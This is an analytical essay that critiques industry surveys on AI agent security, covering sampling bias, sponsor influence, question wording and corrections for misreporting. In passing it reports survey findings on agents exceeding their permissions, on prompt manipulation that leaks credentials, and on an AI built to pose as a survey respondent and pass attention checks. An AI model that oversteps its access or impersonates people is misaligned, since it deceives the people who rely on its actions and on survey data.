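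The survey counted organisations, not agents, although Baron's heading for this finding is "Most AI Agents Do Not Operate as Distinct Identities". The heading also depends on treating a workload identity as borrowed, but a workload identity can identify an agent well if the application runs only one agent.

The executive summary lists the shares for workload identities, shared accounts and human identities, then states that "as a result" 68% cannot clearly distinguish human from agent activity. This causal link is technically plausible, because an agent that uses an employee's login leaves the same log line as the employee. But Baron does not break down the 68% by identity arrangement, so the text does not show that organisations with borrowed identities were worse at telling agents from people. The body of the report makes the weaker claim that borrowed identities make the task more challenging.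 Security Point Break writes that the mix of identities "helps explain" the figure.

Agents acting under human identities cannot account for most of the 68% of organisations that could not very clearly distinguish agent actions from human ones. Only 31% reported that arrangement, so at least 37% of organisations had this difficulty without reporting it. Shared service accounts could account for the rest, since between 43% and 74% of organisations used at least one of the two arrangements, depending on how far the groups overlap. But a shared account usually indicates software, so it causes less confusion between agents and people than between one program and another. Some organisations may have struggled for a simpler reason, such as never collecting their logs in one place.

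CSA could test the explanation with answers it already has. About 71 of the 228 respondents reported agents under human identities, and about 157 did not. In a random sample of that size, a difference of roughly 13 points between the two groups in the share answering "very clearly" would be statistically significant.

Other surveys give quite different figures for the same arrangements. In EMA's survey for Cequence, 54.5% of organisations required unique identities for all agents and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently. Mascellino reports that only 3% of respondents said agents shared credentials or inherited them from user or service accounts, far below Baron's 43% and 31%. EMA's respondents apparently chose the one answer that best described their organisation's approach, while Baron's could tick every arrangement in use. Organisations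 in EMA's 32.2% could therefore have many agents on shared accounts without being counted in the 3%.

In the autumn of 2025, the CSA surveyed organisations for Strata about how their agents log in. According to Strata, 35% used shared service accounts, 44% used static API keys (keys that stay the same until someone replaces them) and 43% used usernames and passwords. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance (2026), describes the last two groups as organisations that "use or plan to use" these methods, so the shares already using them may be lower.

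### Whether companies without agents are counted

According to the Cloud Security Alliance press release, 85% of organisations use agents in production, meaning in live systems rather than tests. But 18% of Baron's respondents said their organisation used no agents. The two figures cannot both be shares of the same respondents, because that would leave at most 82% with any agents at all.

The 85% seems to come from subtracting the 15% who said they did not use agents in production. If CSA asked only organisations with agents, the true share is 85% of 82%, or about 70% of all organisations. If everyone answered, some respondents without agents must have chosen another answer, perhaps "unsure", and the 85% wrongly includes them as users.

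Even 70% would be high compared with the survey for Strata a few months earlier. In that survey, reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 40% of organisations had agents in production, 31% were running pilots or tests and 19% planned to deploy agents within a year. Companies were adopting agents quickly, but probably not quickly enough to explain the whole difference. The surveys also questioned different people, and the one for Strata was about "autonomous" agents, a term some respondents may have understood more narrowly.

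The same uncertainty affects the 68%, because Baron does not state whether respondents without agents answered the question about distinguishing agents from people. The share among organisations that actually use agents depends on what those respondents did:

- If they skipped the question, it is 68%, which is equivalent to 56% of all organisations.
- If they answered and none chose "very clearly", it is 61%.
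- If they all chose "very clearly", on the grounds that every action in their systems was a person's, it is 83%.

The last case is unlikely, since most people without agents would rather answer "unsure". The base therefore probably matters less than the missing "very", which may have made the problem look around 30 points larger.

### What other surveys found

The survey for Strata asked the more informative question of whether organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 28% said they could do so in all environments (the places where agents run, such as a public cloud or a company's own servers). Another 46% could in only some environments, 9% could not at all, and 16% were unsure. Nearly three-quarters could trace agents' actions somewhere, but an incident might well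 happen in an environment where they could not.

End-to-end session tracing, which follows an agent's work from start to finish, was in place at 45% of organisations, and context-aware audit logging at 43%. Another 19% used neither, and 17% did not know. More organisations had session tracing than could trace actions everywhere, perhaps because the tools covered only some of their systems.

Strata's own account makes the results look worse. It changes "a human or system" to "a human sponsor", which is a harder test because tracing an action to a system would no longer count. Strata also writes that nearly 80% of organisations cannot tell in real time what their agents are doing or who is responsible for them. That figure seems to come from the finding that 21% maintained a real-time inventory of their agents. An inventory lists which agents exist, and a company without one could still have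 good logs of what its known agents do.

*Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, a news article about the survey, makes a related mistake. It reports that the 21% could monitor agents' actions in real time and that 31% could trace actions afterwards. The second group seems to be the 32% that, according to CSA, kept an inventory but did not update it in real time. The article also lists "no visibility into AI agent activity" as a challenge that 39% encountered. Only 9% could not trace agents' actions at all, so many of the 39% presumably lacked visibility only in some systems or at some times.

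CSA interprets the demand for human approval as another sign of weak tracing. In the survey, 68% rated human oversight of agents as essential or very important, and 62% required approval for financial transactions. Companies that cannot see what an agent is doing may add a person to check it. But a firm with perfect records might still want someone to approve large payments, because identifying the agent that made a payment does not recover the money.

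The 84% of organisations that doubted they could pass a compliance audit also come from the survey for Strata. Strata writes that less than half were "somewhat confident" of passing. CSA probably counted these respondents among the 84%, because otherwise they could make up at most 16% of the total, and "less than half" would be an odd way to describe them. Similarly, the Aembit headline figure for those unable to distinguish agents from people included some who could do so fairly clearly. If CSA did count the somewhat confident as doubters, more than 34% of respondents would have stronger doubts. An audit also covers more than attribution, so a company could fail because its agents have too much access, even if it can identify every action they take.

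In EMA's survey, according to Cequence, 46.1% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the previous 30 days. This group includes organisations that could produce the record with a lot of effort and those that could produce only part of it. An agent that works in five systems leaves entries in five logs, so the task can be slow even when each entry names the agent. An organisation that can assemble the record may still be unable to tell who instructed the agent.

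Arkose Labs asked the most demanding question, because the 26% who were very confident had to believe they could "definitively" prove that an agent had caused an incident. In its key findings, Arkose Labs describes this as proving an agent's "involvement", which is often easier to prove. For example, a theft committed with the sales agent's stolen key involves the agent's account, even though the agent did not cause the theft.

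In the same survey, 78% believed that current tools could distinguish malicious AI agents. Assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 52% believed this without being very confident of proving that an agent had caused an incident. These answers are compatible because definitive proof has to rule out other explanations, including a person using the agent's credentials. A fraud filter can block a suspicious session on the balance of the evidence, since a mistake may only annoy one customer. The survey did not measure every part of a company's defences on the same scale, so it cannot establish Arkose Labs' claim that attribution is "the weakest link in enterprise defense".

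| Ability | Survey | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish agent actions from human ones | CSA for Aembit | 32% "very clearly" |
| Trace an agent's actions to their context or initiator | CSA for Aembit | 25% strongly agree |
| Trace an agent's actions to a human or system | CSA for Strata | 28% in all environments |
| Prove that an agent caused an incident | Arkose Labs | 26% very confident |
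| Produce a complete 30-day record of one agent's actions | EMA for Cequence | At most 54% "easily" |

Between a quarter and a third of respondents gave the strongest answer to four of these questions. EMA's figure may be higher because it asked about an easier task and surveyed larger companies, more than half of which enforced unique identities.

The other four may agree partly because people choose the top of a scale at similar rates whatever the subject. In Baron's survey, 29% were very confident that they could revoke an agent's access, which is a different ability from telling agents from people. The 28% from the Strata survey is better evidence, because "all environments" describes how much of a company's systems the tracing covers, not how strongly the respondent feels. The largest group in that survey, 46%, could trace agents' actions in only some environments, five times the share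 that could not trace them at all.

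## Who is asked, who pays and how the questions are worded

Most of these surveys on AI agents use opt-in samples, meaning that people choose to take part and nobody knows how likely any particular organisation was to be included. Press releases give percentages "of organisations", as if the respondents represented organisations in general. That would be reasonable if the respondents were a random sample from a list of all organisations, like those statistical offices use when they survey businesses.

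### Who takes part

In November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance's home page had a banner that read "How is your enterprise using AI Agents?" and invited visitors to take a survey before the end of the month. The subject and date match the survey for Zenity. Most visitors to that page probably work in security or sell to people who do. Those who are responsible for agents, or who have just dealt with an incident caused by one, have more reason than most to take the survey.

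Two Cloud Security Alliance online forms from January 2026 appear to belong to the surveys for Token Security and Aembit. *The Age of Autonomous Action* asks about "shadow" agents, which the security team does not know about, and about how organisations retire agents, both prominent subjects in the Token Security results. *Managing Access and Risk in AI-Enabled Environments* covers identity and access, the subject of the Aembit survey. Each form offers a prize draw for fifty $10 gift cards and a pair of AirPods.

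CSA also recruits on its members' forum. In *Cloud Security and AI Trends Survey*, Rempe (2025) invited members to take an earlier survey and offered gift cards, AirPods, and free exams and training for security certificates. Prizes can make a sample less lopsided by attracting some people who have no strong feelings about the subject, but they can also attract people who know nothing about it.

CSA does not publish a response rate. Publishing one would not remove any bias, but it would show readers how large the bias from people not answering could be. If 90% of the people invited had answered, the other 10% could not change the result much, but if only 1% answered, the other 99% could have had quite different experiences.

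Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, show how much this can matter. The two Microsoft researchers were criticising surveys of online fraud and identity theft, but their formula works for any event. Suppose that a population has V victims and N non-victims, and that a share *a* of the victims and a share *b* of the non-victims respond. The survey will then find a victim rate of

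V·a / (V·a + N·b)

For a rare event, a survey's estimate of the victim rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the ratio of victims' response rate to non-victims' response rate. If victims are five times as likely to respond, the estimate is about five times too high. Florêncio and Herley suspect this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, whose victim rate was ten times as high as estimates from other kinds of evidence.

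Agent incidents are more common than phishing losses, which makes the distortion smaller, though still large. If 30% of organisations had an incident and those organisations were twice as likely to respond, the survey would report

(0.30 × 2) / (0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 1) = 46%

The bias can also make incidents look less common than they are. A company that has just leaked customer data may forbid its staff to discuss it, and its security manager may have no time for questionnaires. If organisations with an incident were half as likely to respond as those without one, the same 30% incident rate would appear as 18%.

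Surveys can also distort results by inviting individuals and then reporting on organisations. Suppose 90 firms have one security specialist each, and 20% of those firms had an agent incident. Another ten firms have twenty specialists each, and 60% of those firms had an incident. Then 24 of the 100 firms (24%) had an incident, but 138 of the 290 specialists (48%) work at a firm that had one. Even a random sample of specialists would therefore give a figure about twice the actual share of firms.

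Several colleagues may also answer for the same company, and their answers about the same incident give little more information than one answer would. CSA reports the number of "responses" to each survey and does not mention a limit of one per organisation in its methodology paragraphs.

### What a margin of error covers

News reports on opinion polls often give a margin of error, such as "plus or minus 3 points". This is usually half the width of a 95% confidence interval. Florêncio and Herley use a standard formula that shows how little of the total error this covers:

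x − f[r] = (x − y) + (y − r) + (r − f[r])

Here x is the true figure for the whole population, y is the true figure among the people the surveyors contacted, r is the true figure among those who responded, and f[r] is the figure they reported. The error from contacting only part of the population is x − y, the error from some people not responding is y − r, and the error from wrong answers is r − f[r].

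A margin of error estimates the likely size of x − y, assuming the surveyors chose whom to contact at random. It leaves out the other two terms. Recruiting people through a website banner is not random selection, so for these surveys the margin does not properly estimate x − y either.

For a random sample of n respondents in which a share p answered yes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows what this margin would be for four of the best-known results.

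| Survey | Respondents | Result | Margin if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | 107 | 54% had an incident or near-miss | ±9 points |
| CSA for Aembit | 228 | 68% could not "very clearly" tell agents from people | ±6 points |
| CSA for Token Security | 418 | 65% had an agent-related incident | ±5 points |
| CSA for Zenity | 445 | 47% had an incident involving an agent | ±5 points |

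These margins are useful as a minimum estimate of the error, since an opt-in sample is unlikely to be more accurate than a random sample of the same size. But writing "47%, plus or minus 5 points" would imply that the share among all organisations almost certainly lies between 42% and 52%, which the survey does not support.

A larger sample reduces the margin of error but doesn't make the sample more representative. Darktrace's 1,540 respondents would give a margin of about 2.5 points. In the earlier example, where organisations with an incident were twice as likely to respond, a million responses would still give 46% instead of the true 30%.

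Results for subgroups are much less certain than results for all respondents. VentureBeat reports that 52.6% of organisations with a confirmed incident planned to adopt, add or replace agent security tools within the next ninety days, and calls this "majority behavior". Only about 19 organisations had a confirmed incident, so that majority is ten organisations. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of ±22 points.

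### Why two similar surveys found 47% and 65%

The surveys for Zenity and Token Security offer a good test of how far such figures can vary. CSA ran both, within about four months, and in both it asked IT and security professionals about incidents in the past year. The incident rate was 47% in one and 65% in the other. If both samples were random, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 445 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 418) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

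The 18-point gap is more than five standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large about once in ten million pairs of surveys. Even if every response had a duplicate from the same company, the gap would still be almost four standard errors, so some other difference between the surveys must explain it.

Time can explain only a little of the difference between the two surveys, because the twelve-month periods they asked about overlap by at least eight months. For the share of organisations with an incident to rise from 47% to 65%, about a third of those without one would have had to suffer their first within two to four months.

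The wording is a more likely cause. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) describes the Zenity figure as covering security incidents, while the "AI agent-related incidents" in the Token Security survey need not concern security. Token Security lists "unintended business actions" and "customer-facing delays" among their effects. If an automated process at the office-equipment firm sends renewal offers three days late, a respondent might count the delay as an incident in Token Security's survey but not in Zenity's.

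The two surveys may also have treated organisations without agents differently. In CSA's survey for Strata, from the same autumn as Zenity's, 71% of organisations had agents in production or in trials. If the same was true of Zenity's respondents, and all of them answered the incident question, the 47% would equal 66% of the organisations with agents. If CSA put the question in the Token Security survey only to organisations with agents, that difference alone would explain the gap.

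An option to answer "don't know" could have a similar effect. If 28% of Zenity's respondents had chosen it, the 47% who reported an incident would be 65% of those who gave a definite answer. CSA has not published the answer options or said which respondents saw the question, so these calculations show only that ordinary choices in a questionnaire could meaningfully change the results.

Recruitment is another possibility. The Zenity banner was neutral, while the form that matches the Token Security survey mentions "unexpected autonomous workflows" on its welcome page. People who had just discovered such a workflow may have been more inclined to continue. By Florêncio and Herley's formula, the same population could produce both results if organisations with an incident were about twice as over-represented in the Token Security survey as in Zenity's:

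(0.65 / 0.35) / (0.47 / 0.53) = 2.1

That is a strong effect for one line on a welcome page, so recruitment probably explains less of the gap than wording and the treatment of organisations without agents. The surveys also had different sponsors, and each sponsor helped write its own questionnaire. Any influence the sponsors had on the results would have come through the wording, so the two are hard to separate.

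Two CSA surveys with similar respondents and apparently similar questions differed by almost 20 points, although each had a calculated margin of error of ±5 points. Until CSA publishes both questionnaires, that gap is a better guide to the uncertainty than any margin of error.

### What a sponsor pays for

Sponsors can influence a survey from the start by choosing its subject. On its sponsorship page, the Cloud Security Alliance offers companies a survey on a topic of their choice. The benefits listed for sponsors in CyberEdge's *Multi-vendor Survey Report* include new sales leads and "Validating the need for your product or service category". Sponsors seeking that validation have an interest in the survey finding a problem.

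The subjects of CSA's surveys match what the sponsors sell. Token Security's software finds agents and manages them until they are retired. Its survey's headline finding was that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents, and it also found that only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Zenity's software monitors agents while they run, and its survey led with agents that exceed their permissions. Zenity (2026) recommends the report to security leaders as data for making the case "internally for dedicated AI agent security investment".

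Sponsors also help write the questions in CSA's surveys on agents. In a press release about a survey on cloud risk, however, Cloud Security Alliance (2021) said that sponsors had "no added influence on the content development". CSA may have changed its policy since then, or it may offer several kinds of sponsorship on different terms.

Some sponsors have said what they expected to find. Token Security (2026) wrote that the results "confirmed what we've suspected", and Strata expected "some challenges" but reported "a full-blown identity crisis". Expecting a problem is reasonable, since few people would pay for a survey on something they thought was fine. But a company that suspects organisations have unknown agents will ask about them, and may not think to ask how many of those agents did any harm.

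Press coverage can then strengthen the sponsor's message. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, describes 65% of respondents as two-thirds of firms, and "related" incidents as incidents that agents caused.

There is still a good case for sponsored surveys. Without Aembit's money, there might be no figures on how often agents act under employees' identities. CSA's analysts interpret the results themselves and publish some that do little to help the sponsor. In the Token Security survey, for example, 66% of organisations had clear guardrails for their agents and only 13% let agents operate fully autonomously. A sponsor's interest also does not make a respondent's answer false.

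The incident rates give only weak evidence that sponsors inflate them. NeuralTrust sells agent security, yet its survey's rate of one in five is among the lowest. VentureBeat's survey had no named sponsor, and its rate of incidents and near-misses at larger companies was within two percentage points of the comparable figure in EMA's survey for Cequence. Sponsors' influence is much easier to see in which questions the surveys ask and which answers the headlines report.

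VentureBeat is more open than most about the limits of its survey. It calls the sample "self-selected" and "not a probability sample", and treats the results as a rough indication. It also publishes the respondents' roles, industries and company sizes, so readers can see whom the results might represent. Technology and software companies make up 23% of the sample, and 67% of respondents work at companies with 101 to 1,000 employees.

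VentureBeat has commercial interests too. Like most trade publications, it earns money from advertising, sponsored articles and events, and technology companies are likely customers for all three. VentureBeat describes its respondents as "buyer-credible" because 45% make the final decision on AI purchases and another 30% recommend or influence them. It also asked which security products they were considering. The answers are useful market research for vendors, who also benefit from the report's emphasis on what companies have yet to buy. But VentureBeat also found that specialist agent security products "barely register" among the tools in use, a finding that the makers of those products would be unlikely to pay to publish.

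### How wording changes the answers

VentureBeat's surveys also show how much a question's wording can matter. In April and May 2026, 26% of 110 respondents said they used OpenAI's security controls for their agents. In June, 51% of 107 did. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and usage is unlikely to have doubled within weeks. VentureBeat notes that the questions were worded differently and that the June one covered every product a respondent had in place. It advises readers to trust the general pattern more than the individual percentages.

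People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence, or agreement bias. Schuman and Presser describe a classic experiment in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a similar group agreed with the opposite statement.

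Baron's report on the Aembit survey gives results for six statements about agents, and a majority agreed with every one.

| Statement | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation could make an agent reveal credentials | 48% | 33% | 81% |
| Agents create access pathways that are hard to monitor | 51% | 28% | 79% |
| Agents often receive more access than necessary | 53% | 21% | 74% |
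| We can trace an agent's actions to their context or initiator | 44% | 25% | 69% |
| Our policies explicitly separate agents from human users | 34% | 30% | 64% |
| Our teams describe agents inconsistently | 43% | 20% | 63% |

Respondents agreed with both the four alarming statements and the two that reflect well on companies. For each statement, more people agreed "somewhat" than "strongly", as one would expect if many had no firm view. Agreement bias probably raised all six totals, but it cannot fully explain them, because respondents were clearly more willing to agree about prompt manipulation than about inconsistent descriptions.

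CSA could measure the effect by giving half the respondents the opposite statement, such as "agents usually receive only the access they need". If 26% agreed with that, the 74% figure would look reliable, but if half did, many of the 74% would have agreed out of politeness or haste.

The form that matches the Token Security survey is advertised as taking five minutes for about 29 questions, or roughly ten seconds each. The one that matches Aembit's allows nine minutes for about 30, or 18 seconds each. Respondents who keep to these times don't have time to check a log or ask a colleague, so they will often choose the first answer that seems about right.

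The option to answer "unsure" matters most for questions of fact. In Baron's survey, 33% of respondents were unsure how often their organisation changed its agents' credentials, but only 3% were unsure how confident they felt about agents' identities and access. Without the option, those 33% would have had to guess or skip the question about credentials. Excluding them raises the share whose organisations rarely or never changed credentials from 9% to 13%.

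A missing "none" option can make a problem appear universal. It may be the reason that no organisation with an incident in the Token Security survey reported escaping unharmed, a result that Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats. If only 2% of organisations with an incident generally came through unharmed, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 272, about the number in the survey, would be

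0.98²⁷² = 0.004, or 0.4%

None of the 272 respondents gave the answer "no material impact", which makes more sense if the form did not offer it. At ten seconds per question, somebody would probably have ticked it by mistake if it had been there. However, Token Security puts the words in quotation marks, which could mean that it was an option.

### Careless, dishonest and artificial respondents

Some people answer at random, and some lie. Florêncio and Herley point out that this can ruin a survey about a rare event. If a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% habitually invent answers, up to half of the apparent victims could be invented. A larger sample does not help, because the number of invented answers grows with it.

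A few false answers have little effect on the results of a yes-or-no question about something common. If 18% of organisations had a confirmed incident and 1% of the other respondents invented one, the reported rate would rise by less than a percentage point. But if a fifth of all respondents answered yes or no at random, a true rate of 18% would appear as about 24%.

The argument about rare events applies even more strongly to the respondents themselves. The surveys often require senior people at large companies, who are rare in any general panel. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members, of whom 500 are really security chiefs. If just 0.5% of the others claim to be security chiefs to collect the fee, the panel will have about as many impostors as real ones. If the impostors make up half the sample and answer yes or no at random, a true incident rate of 20% will appear as 35%.

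Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reported that 12% of respondents under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. An agency can reduce false claims like this by checking names and employers against a professional directory. Telephone interviews, which Teleport used for its survey of infrastructure leaders, also make it harder to pretend to be an executive. An open link with a prize draw offers less protection, although a small chance of winning a $10 gift card gives people little incentive to lie.

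AI has made fake survey respondents harder to detect. Survey designers traditionally catch bots and careless people with attention checks, which are questions whose correct answer is obvious to anyone who reads them. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of these checks. It could also keep its answers consistent with an invented person, so looking for contradictions would not reliably expose it.

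Real people also use AI to answer surveys. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants surveyed through an online research platform had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Baron's survey included an open-ended question about respondents' biggest concerns. Security professionals may behave differently from Zhang and colleagues' participants, but they have access to the same tools.

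Nobody has shown that artificial respondents affected any of the surveys on agents. If they did, the effect might not be random. A language model answering as a security chief could draw on material about security chiefs in its training data, including press releases about earlier surveys. It might report an incident because the published figures suggest that most companies have had one.

### Why losses are harder to survey than incidents

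The best-known part of Florêncio and Herley's critique concerns estimates of money lost. In a survey of 1,000 people that represents a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimated national loss. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, the analysts discarded two of almost 5,000 answers as unreliable. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total.

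These errors do not cancel out, because a respondent who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by millions. A few victims also account for most of the money actually lost. Even a perfectly random sample of honest respondents may contain too many or too few of them, which makes the average unstable.

One false answer has little effect on the result of a yes-or-no question, because every respondent counts equally. It changes the result by about 0.9 percentage points in a survey of 107 people and by about 0.2 in a survey of 418. A single exaggerated answer could not have produced the incident rates of 47% and 65%, though both may well be misleading for other reasons.

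Florêncio and Herley's points about who responds, who lies and how vague categories are do apply to incident rates. They describe a respondent to the 2006 survey who reported a $999,999 theft of intellectual property as identity theft. Someone who sees the survey as a chance to complain may include an event that the question was never meant to cover, and "AI agent-related incident" is vague enough to allow this.

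Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" could be placed in the surveys they examined. Adam Shostack, a security specialist who had also criticised such surveys, largely agreed, but in Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) he tried to make "a small exception" for some of them. Florêncio and Herley's conclusion is too harsh for the incident rates, because it rests heavily on problems with averages and totals that a yes-or-no question avoids.

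A few very large losses could distort any future estimate of what agent incidents cost. In the Token Security survey, 35% reported financial losses, which is about 95 organisations if the figure refers only to those with an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance did not publish any amounts. Suppose that 94 of the 95 had lost $20,000 each and one had lost $20 million. The average loss would be about $230,000, more than eleven times what almost all of them lost, and its accuracy would depend on that one respondent's figure. The median, the loss of the organisation in the middle, would still be $20,000. Florêncio and Herley recommend disregarding any loss estimate that comes without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are.

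## What respondents cannot see, and what that does to the reported rates

Even a careful and honest respondent may not know whether an AI agent caused an incident. Suppose a competitor obtains the office-equipment firm's customer list, and the log shows an export under the login that Jo Brook and the sales agent share. The firm's security manager can't tell from the log which of them made the export, but still has to choose an answer when a survey asks whether the firm had an agent incident in the past year.

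Security Boulevard's *Survey: AI Agents Are Now Biggest Threat to Cybersecurity* (2025) covers a poll of 200 North American security leaders for 1Password, which sells a password manager. Half reported a confirmed or suspected incident caused by AI or AI agents in the previous six months, but only 21% said they had full visibility of the AI tools in use. At least 29% therefore reported such an incident without full visibility. They may still have been right, because it is possible to find the cause of one incident without seeing every AI tool in the organisation.

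### Errors in both directions

If the agent exported the list but the security manager decides that Brook did it by hand, the firm will probably treat the leak as theft by an employee, and the survey will miss an agent incident. The survey also misses incidents that nobody notices, such as when the agent sends one customer's contract terms to another customer, who deletes the email unread.

Respondents can just as easily report an agent incident that never happened. Suppose an ordinary script sends invoices to the wrong addresses. The sales team, which calls everything automated "the AI", tells the manager that the AI did it, and the manager reports it as an agent incident.

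The agent's account partly determines which mistake is more likely. When an agent works under an employee's login, people will tend to mistake its actions for the employee's, but when it shares a service account with the invoicing system, they may blame it for that system's faults. Both arrangements were common in Baron's survey, so neither error is likely to be rare.

When the evidence is unclear, respondents' expectations may also influence their answers. In the Arkose Labs survey, 87% agreed that agents with legitimate credentials pose a greater insider threat than human employees, and a manager who believes this may suspect the agent first.

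Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. In its press release on the Aembit survey, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that 42% of organisations contain an agent by shutting down the computing environment it runs in. This is quick, but it can erase working files that might have shown what the agent did and why.

Few respondents who cannot tell what happened seem to answer "don't know". Hardly any of EMA's respondents said they were unsure whether an agent had acted out of scope, although almost half could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions. Some of those who knew of no such action had probably never been able to check.

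### What finding an unknown agent shows

In the survey for Token Security, 68% of organisations were confident in their visibility into agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half must have reported both. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that the discoveries contradict the confidence, and Token Security calls the difference a "confidence gap".

An organisation that discovers an unknown agent had previously missed it, but was able to find it. Organisations that never search for agents will not discover any, so those that found none may include both the best-informed and the worst-informed.

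The two answers also refer to different times. A firm might have bought a search tool in June, found five unknown agents, and been confident by the following January that it knew about all of them. Repeated discoveries are harder to reconcile with confidence. In the survey, 41% of respondents had found unknown agents more than once, and at least 9% had done so and were also confident. Even so, a firm where employees build new agents every week could make repeated discoveries because it finds each one promptly. The published results do not show how long the agents had been running when they were found.

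In CSA's survey, 82% of enterprises had discovered agents they previously did not know about. CSA's headline that 82% "have" unknown agents misreports this, because an agent is no longer unknown once the firm has discovered it. These firms may well have other agents that are still unknown, but the survey did not count them.

How often an organisation checks for agents also affects what it finds. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 59% of organisations in the same survey monitored agents periodically, and Token Security reports that only 16% did so continuously in real time. Suppose an organisation lists its agents every 90 days, and an employee creates one that runs for 14 days. The chance that a check falls within those 14 days is 14/90, or about 16%. If none does, the organisation will learn of the agent only if it keeps records of deleted agents or something goes wrong.

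Similar doubts apply to estimates of how many agents companies fail to monitor. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) reports that organisations in Gravitee's December survey left an average of 53% of their agents without active monitoring and security. Respondents could count only the agents they knew about. David Shipley, who heads a security training firm, told CSO Online that the true share was higher. He is probably right, because companies are unlikely to be monitoring agents they don't know about.

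A firm can estimate how many agents it has missed by searching twice with different methods. If a search of login records finds 40 agents, a search of network traffic finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the firm knows of 50. The traffic search found half of the agents that the login search found. If it also found half of all the agents, the total is 60, and ten remain unknown. The true total is probably higher, because an agent that is hard to find by one method is often hard to find by the other.

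Respondents may also know that an agent exists without knowing what it has done. An agent's owner is the person most likely to know, but many agents have no owner. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. If an agent without an owner sends a customer the wrong file, the security manager may have nobody to ask about it.

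### Executives, security staff and other employees

People in different jobs also see different parts of a company. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries. Of the executives, 65% found their organisation's AI usage policies very clear, compared with only 43% of the workers. This gap is about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Executives often approve such policies, while workers have to find and apply them.

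Okta also found that 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while 52% of workers had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval. It concludes that the executives' confidence is misplaced. That may be true, but the two figures do not establish it, because a company can detect tools it has not approved. The question to workers also covered chatbots, so they had not necessarily used agents, and Okta does not match executives with workers from the same companies.

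Security chiefs were much less confident than these executives. In a later survey by the same research firm, Okta found that 47% of security chiefs were confident they could identify all the agents in their environment. This question was stricter because it asked about "all" agents, which may explain part of the difference.

A similar gap appears in confidence about detection. In the March survey, 95% of executives were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. In CSA's survey for Zenity, only 16% of IT and security professionals had high confidence in detecting threats specific to agents, and 44% had low or no confidence, so at most 56% were even moderately confident.

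Surveys of managers can miss incidents that only employees know about. *Misplaced Trust*, from Dashlane, another password-manager vendor, draws on answers from 800 IT and security leaders and 3,000 workers in the US, the UK and France. It concludes that employees are giving agents access to their work accounts and that many IT and security teams do not know. Dashlane's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026) reports that 72% of businesses had a security incident related to agents' credentials or access in the past year. If the leaders supplied that figure, it leaves out incidents involving logins they did not know agents had. A leader might also have recorded such an incident as an ordinary stolen password.

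Some survey figures on confidence and incidents contradict each other less than they seem to. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* contrasts the 88% of organisations that reported incidents to Gravitee with the 82% of executives who were confident that their policies protected against unauthorised agent actions. But the 88% includes suspected incidents, the two figures may come from different samples, and a firm may have improved its policies after an incident.

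In EMA's survey, 92% of respondents were confident that their governance could keep pace with agents, although 67.8% had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. According to SecureWorld, EMA interprets the delays as a sign that governance comes too late. But a review that stops an unsafe agent from going live is evidence that governance worked.

### Correcting a reported rate

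Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They describe the test by two numbers, its sensitivity and its false-positive rate. For a survey on agents, sensitivity is the share of organisations with an agent incident that report one. The false-positive rate is the share of organisations without an agent incident that report one anyway. The survey will then find

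reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 20 of 100 organisations had an agent incident, that sensitivity is 60% and that the false-positive rate is 30%. Then 12 of the 20 report their incident, and 24 of the other 80 report one by mistake. The reported rate is 36%, almost twice the true rate of 20%, and two-thirds of the organisations that reported an incident did not have one.

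Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It rearranges the formula to give

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The table applies this to CSA's survey for Zenity, in which 47% of organisations reported an incident. Nobody has measured that survey's sensitivity or false positives, so the inputs are illustrative.

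| Sensitivity | 10% false positives | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 68% | 57% | 35% |
| 80% | 53% | 45% | 34% | 18% |
| 95% | 44% | 36% | 26% | 13% |

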